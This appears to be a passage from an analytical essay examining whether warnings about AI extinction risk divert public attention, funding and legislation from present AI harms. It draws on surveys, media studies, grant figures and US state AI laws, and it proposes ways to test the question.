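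In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that people can discuss distant dangers without necessarily becoming less alert to current ones. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), treats the result in much the same way, as evidence that future risks don't distract individuals from present ones, which leaves open whether they divert funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

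Narayanan, the computer scientist who expects AI to change the economy slowly, went further. When the article appeared, he wrote that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. His view, an informed judgement about politics rather than a measurement, was that campaigners against present harms and those against extinction had often benefited from each other's work, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

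### Grunewald's review of 2023

Swoboda and colleagues based much of their reply to the distraction argument on an earlier review by Grunewald, who works on AI governance and is closer to the people who fear extinction. In late 2023 Grunewald examined what had happened since the pause letter and the statement on extinction made headlines that spring. President Biden's October executive order covered bias, fraud and privacy as well as larger dangers. Google searches for AI ethics organisations and their best-known advocates had mostly held steady or risen, and the advocates were gaining Twitter followers at least as fast as before.

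Grunewald also used a statistical model of searches since January 2022 to try to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of general excitement about AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a typical swing), searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

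These estimates are fragile, as Grunewald admits. The model assumes that nothing else moved both kinds of search, so a lawsuit or a new product that affected both could distort the results. It even implied that interest in extinction slightly reduced searches for Christiano, one of the best-known researchers on the subject. Foundations often decide on grants months in advance, so their 2023 giving could not yet show much of a reaction. Some of the evidence also pointed the other way, since three of the four roundtables on risk at the British government's AI summit that November dealt with catastrophic dangers. Grunewald thought this natural for an international meeting, because bias is easier to deal with domestically than extinction.

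The review was a reasonable first look, and it counts against the prediction that concern for present harms would collapse within months. But it can't show what happened afterwards, and its best example, Biden's executive order, was later revoked.

### News and opinion pages

News coverage of AI harms mentions extinction less often than critics of that concern might expect. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, examined 16,312 English-language articles that reported harms from AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About 51 per cent mentioned harms to society, such as job losses and political deception, and 33 per cent mentioned legal harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Only 7 per cent mentioned existential risks. A language model assigned the categories, and in a test on 1,060 items it put about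 15 per cent in a plainly wrong one. Errors of that size are unlikely to explain the gap between 7 and 51 per cent. Paywalls and dead links also kept most articles out of the sample.

An average over nearly three years could hide a few months in which coverage of extinction displaced everything else. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, tracked the debate in Sweden over time. They read 74 newspaper opinion pieces about AI published up to October 2023, and classified 31 as mainly about short-term risks, 11 as mainly about long-term risks and the rest as about neither. Pieces on short-term risks increased most after the release of ChatGPT. None of the pieces by politicians were about long-term risks. One member of the team, Moa Johansson, had co-written two of the pieces, including one with a headline saying that scaremongering about AI hides the real problems,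 so a colleague classified those two.

Seventy-four articles from one country are a small sample, and a writer may take up bias because extinction is in the news, in which case attention to future risks would increase attention to present ones. However, *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that references to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" with no further explanation became more common after ChatGPT. Readers who see only these references learn nothing about biased hiring or superintelligence.

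### Which warnings move people to act?

Worry does not necessarily lead to action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act on AI, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of fifteen questions, respondents saw four of the eighteen messages and picked the most and least persuasive. They therefore had to choose between messages, which the Zurich ratings did not require.

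Messages about jobs ranked first overall, those about children second, and those about existential risk last. Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk ranked fourth of six, although the paper's summary says it came last in every group. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could sharply lower its average. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. The survey recorded what people thought would move them, without requiring them to sign anything.

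Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want the public to demand action on AI, and they take the risk of extinction seriously. But they advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children rather than extinction, hoping to create political demand for rules that also reduce that risk. This could plausibly create demand for rules, since politicians already talk this way. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how 33 parliaments discuss AI and work, found that lost jobs and income made up 53 per cent of what members said about threats. It is more doubtful that the rules would reduce the risk of extinction, because voters who are angry about chatbots and children will probably get a law on that subject, which need not do anything about superintelligence.

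The results should partly reassure people who campaign against present harms, because warnings of extinction do not seem to compete strongly for the public's energy. But inequality was also among the weaker themes, so people don't rally against a harm just because it is already happening. The survey did not test discrimination separately, but a campaigner against biased hiring software may lose more attention to stories about children than to stories about extinction.

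Present and future AI risks also compete with other issues for attention. Trippenbach and colleagues describe an earlier survey in which about 10,000 people in five countries ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change or unemployment.

### Following the money

Nobody publishes complete and comparable totals for spending on AI safety and AI ethics. Companies employ many safety researchers without saying what they cost, and some work, such as stopping a chatbot from encouraging suicide, belongs under both headings. The available figures cover individual gifts and pledges.

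| Money | Amount | Date and period |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment in American AI | About $100 billion | 2024, one year |
| Gift to the Future of Life Institute, for work on existential risk | More than $600 million | 2021, one gift |
| Pledge by ten American foundations, for work on present harms | More than $200 million | November 2023, no timetable |
| Ford Foundation grant to the Algorithmic Justice League | $1.33 million | August 2023, over three years |

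The investment figure comes from *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), and the last two rows come from Grunewald's review. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives the date of the gift to the Future of Life Institute as 2024, when it made headlines. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the money in 2021, well before ChatGPT was released.

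In 2024, private investors put as much money into American AI every two or three days as the institute received from Buterin. Half of one per cent of that year's investment would be $500 million, more than twice the foundations' pledge. Campaigners on both sides would therefore gain much more from a small share of the industry's money than from each other's funding.

These sums still don't show what the donors would otherwise have funded. Around the same time, Buterin gave cryptocurrency worth about $1 billion on paper to Covid relief in India, so fighting biased algorithms may not have been his next choice. He is only one donor, though an unusually large one.

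Grants for work on present harms were still growing in 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation promised the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. Its 2023 grant to the group came to about $443,000 a year. Ford also raised its yearly support for Gebru's research institute from about $333,000 to $550,000. These figures count against the claim that donors abandoned work on present harms as soon as extinction became a popular concern, but the grants might have grown faster if it hadn't.

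### What American states have passed

State AI laws passed in 2025 mostly dealt with present harms, which suggests that concern about extinction had not taken over lawmakers' attention. *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Babwah Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) counts 159 AI laws that year. *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), from MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for business clients, used a different definition and counted 136 by late November, of which 65 concerned deepfakes. The figures for 2026 come mainly from *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026).

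| Subject | 2025 | 2026, up to 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| All AI laws | 159 | 109 (121 by the same date in 2025) |
| Deepfakes | 65, in MultiState's count | No comparable count |
| Companion chatbots | 2 (California and New York) | 14 |
| Broad laws against discrimination by algorithms | None, after dozens of bills failed | Colorado narrowed its 2024 law |
| Safety rules for the most advanced models | 2 (California and New York) | Illinois legislators passed a bill, and Connecticut protected whistleblowers |

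Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, but in 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent.

The table supports critics on one point. Discrimination is perhaps the harm they have stressed most, and rules against it lost ground just as the first laws on catastrophic risk passed. Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad discrimination rules in 2026. Narrower protections have survived in some places. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026) reports that new state laws require employers to audit AI used in hiring decisions and to guard against discrimination.

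Pressure from the Trump administration could explain the timing at least as well as the distraction argument does. Babwah Brennen and colleagues attribute the failure of the discrimination bills partly to the administration's opposition to diversity programmes. They also think its attempt to block state AI laws provoked some Democratic states into passing stronger ones, including New York's law on advanced models. Federal pressure could therefore have weakened one kind of law and encouraged the other without lawmakers' attention shifting between them. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety, which may have helped to steer legislators towards chatbots.

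Bills that fail also take up legislators' time. Of the state bills classified in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025), 2.9 per cent concerned the most advanced models and another 5.4 per cent "AI safety", while 11.7 per cent concerned high-risk automated decisions and 9.6 per cent employment. These shares are only a rough guide to how legislators spend their time, because a short ban on fake nude images counts as much as a safety bill that companies fight for months.

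Hopes of growth probably did more than fears of extinction to draw attention away from discrimination in the reports of state AI committees, which study AI before legislators draft bills. Migineishvili and colleagues read all 18 reports published so far. Eleven discussed discrimination. None discussed AI pursuing goals of its own, a subject covered in 48 per cent of the research papers used for comparison. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside contributors came from industry, yet the report shows no sign that companies used talk of extinction to distract officials. The committees gave more weight to AI's benefits than to its risks across the economy.

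### Claims that survive, and claims that nobody has tested

The evidence is strongest against the claims that warnings of extinction make ordinary people care less about present harms and that they stop legislatures from acting on those harms at all. The weaker claim that some bills would have passed if legislators had spent less time on catastrophic risk is still open, as are the claims that attention to extinction draws donors and researchers away from present harms and that it helps companies get softer rules. No experiment could refute the moral claim that present victims should come first, whatever the effect on budgets.

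Researchers could test the claim about money with public records, because American private foundations must list their grants in their tax returns. They could identify foundations that began to fund work on extinction risk after the spring of 2023, match them with similar foundations that did not, and compare what each group gave to work on present harms before and after.

Suppose foundations in both groups at first gave an average of $1 million a year to present harms. Those that began funding work on extinction risk now give $1.1 million to present harms, and the others give $1.3 million. Giving has risen in both groups, but the comparison suggests that the first group would have given $200,000 more if it had not taken up extinction risk. If that group also spends $2 million a year on extinction risk, each of those dollars has displaced ten cents for present harms. The team should also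 track grants for malaria and other causes, since the money may have come from there. The main weakness of the comparison is that foundations choose what to fund, so a new director might explain both the extinction funding and the smaller rise in giving to present harms. Donors who give through companies can also keep their grants private.

Testing whether attention to future risks takes legislative time away from present ones would require an experiment. Researchers could pick one technology committee in each of the 99 state legislative chambers and send a random half of them an accurate briefing on extinction risk from AI. The rest would get an equally long briefing on something unrelated, such as water rights. Over the next session, the researchers would count the hours each committee spent on discrimination, deepfakes, catastrophic risk and subjects other than AI. If hours on discrimination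 fell while hours on water stayed the same, critics would have the evidence they now lack. The results would support Narayanan's view if hours on every AI subject rose together.

One session would probably be too short. If the time committees spend on present harms typically varies by about ten hours from one committee to another, a comparison of 99 committees could reliably detect only a difference of at least five or six hours. Detecting smaller effects would require several sessions or more committees. Critics could still object to a clear finding of no effect, because a single briefing is much weaker than three years of headlines.
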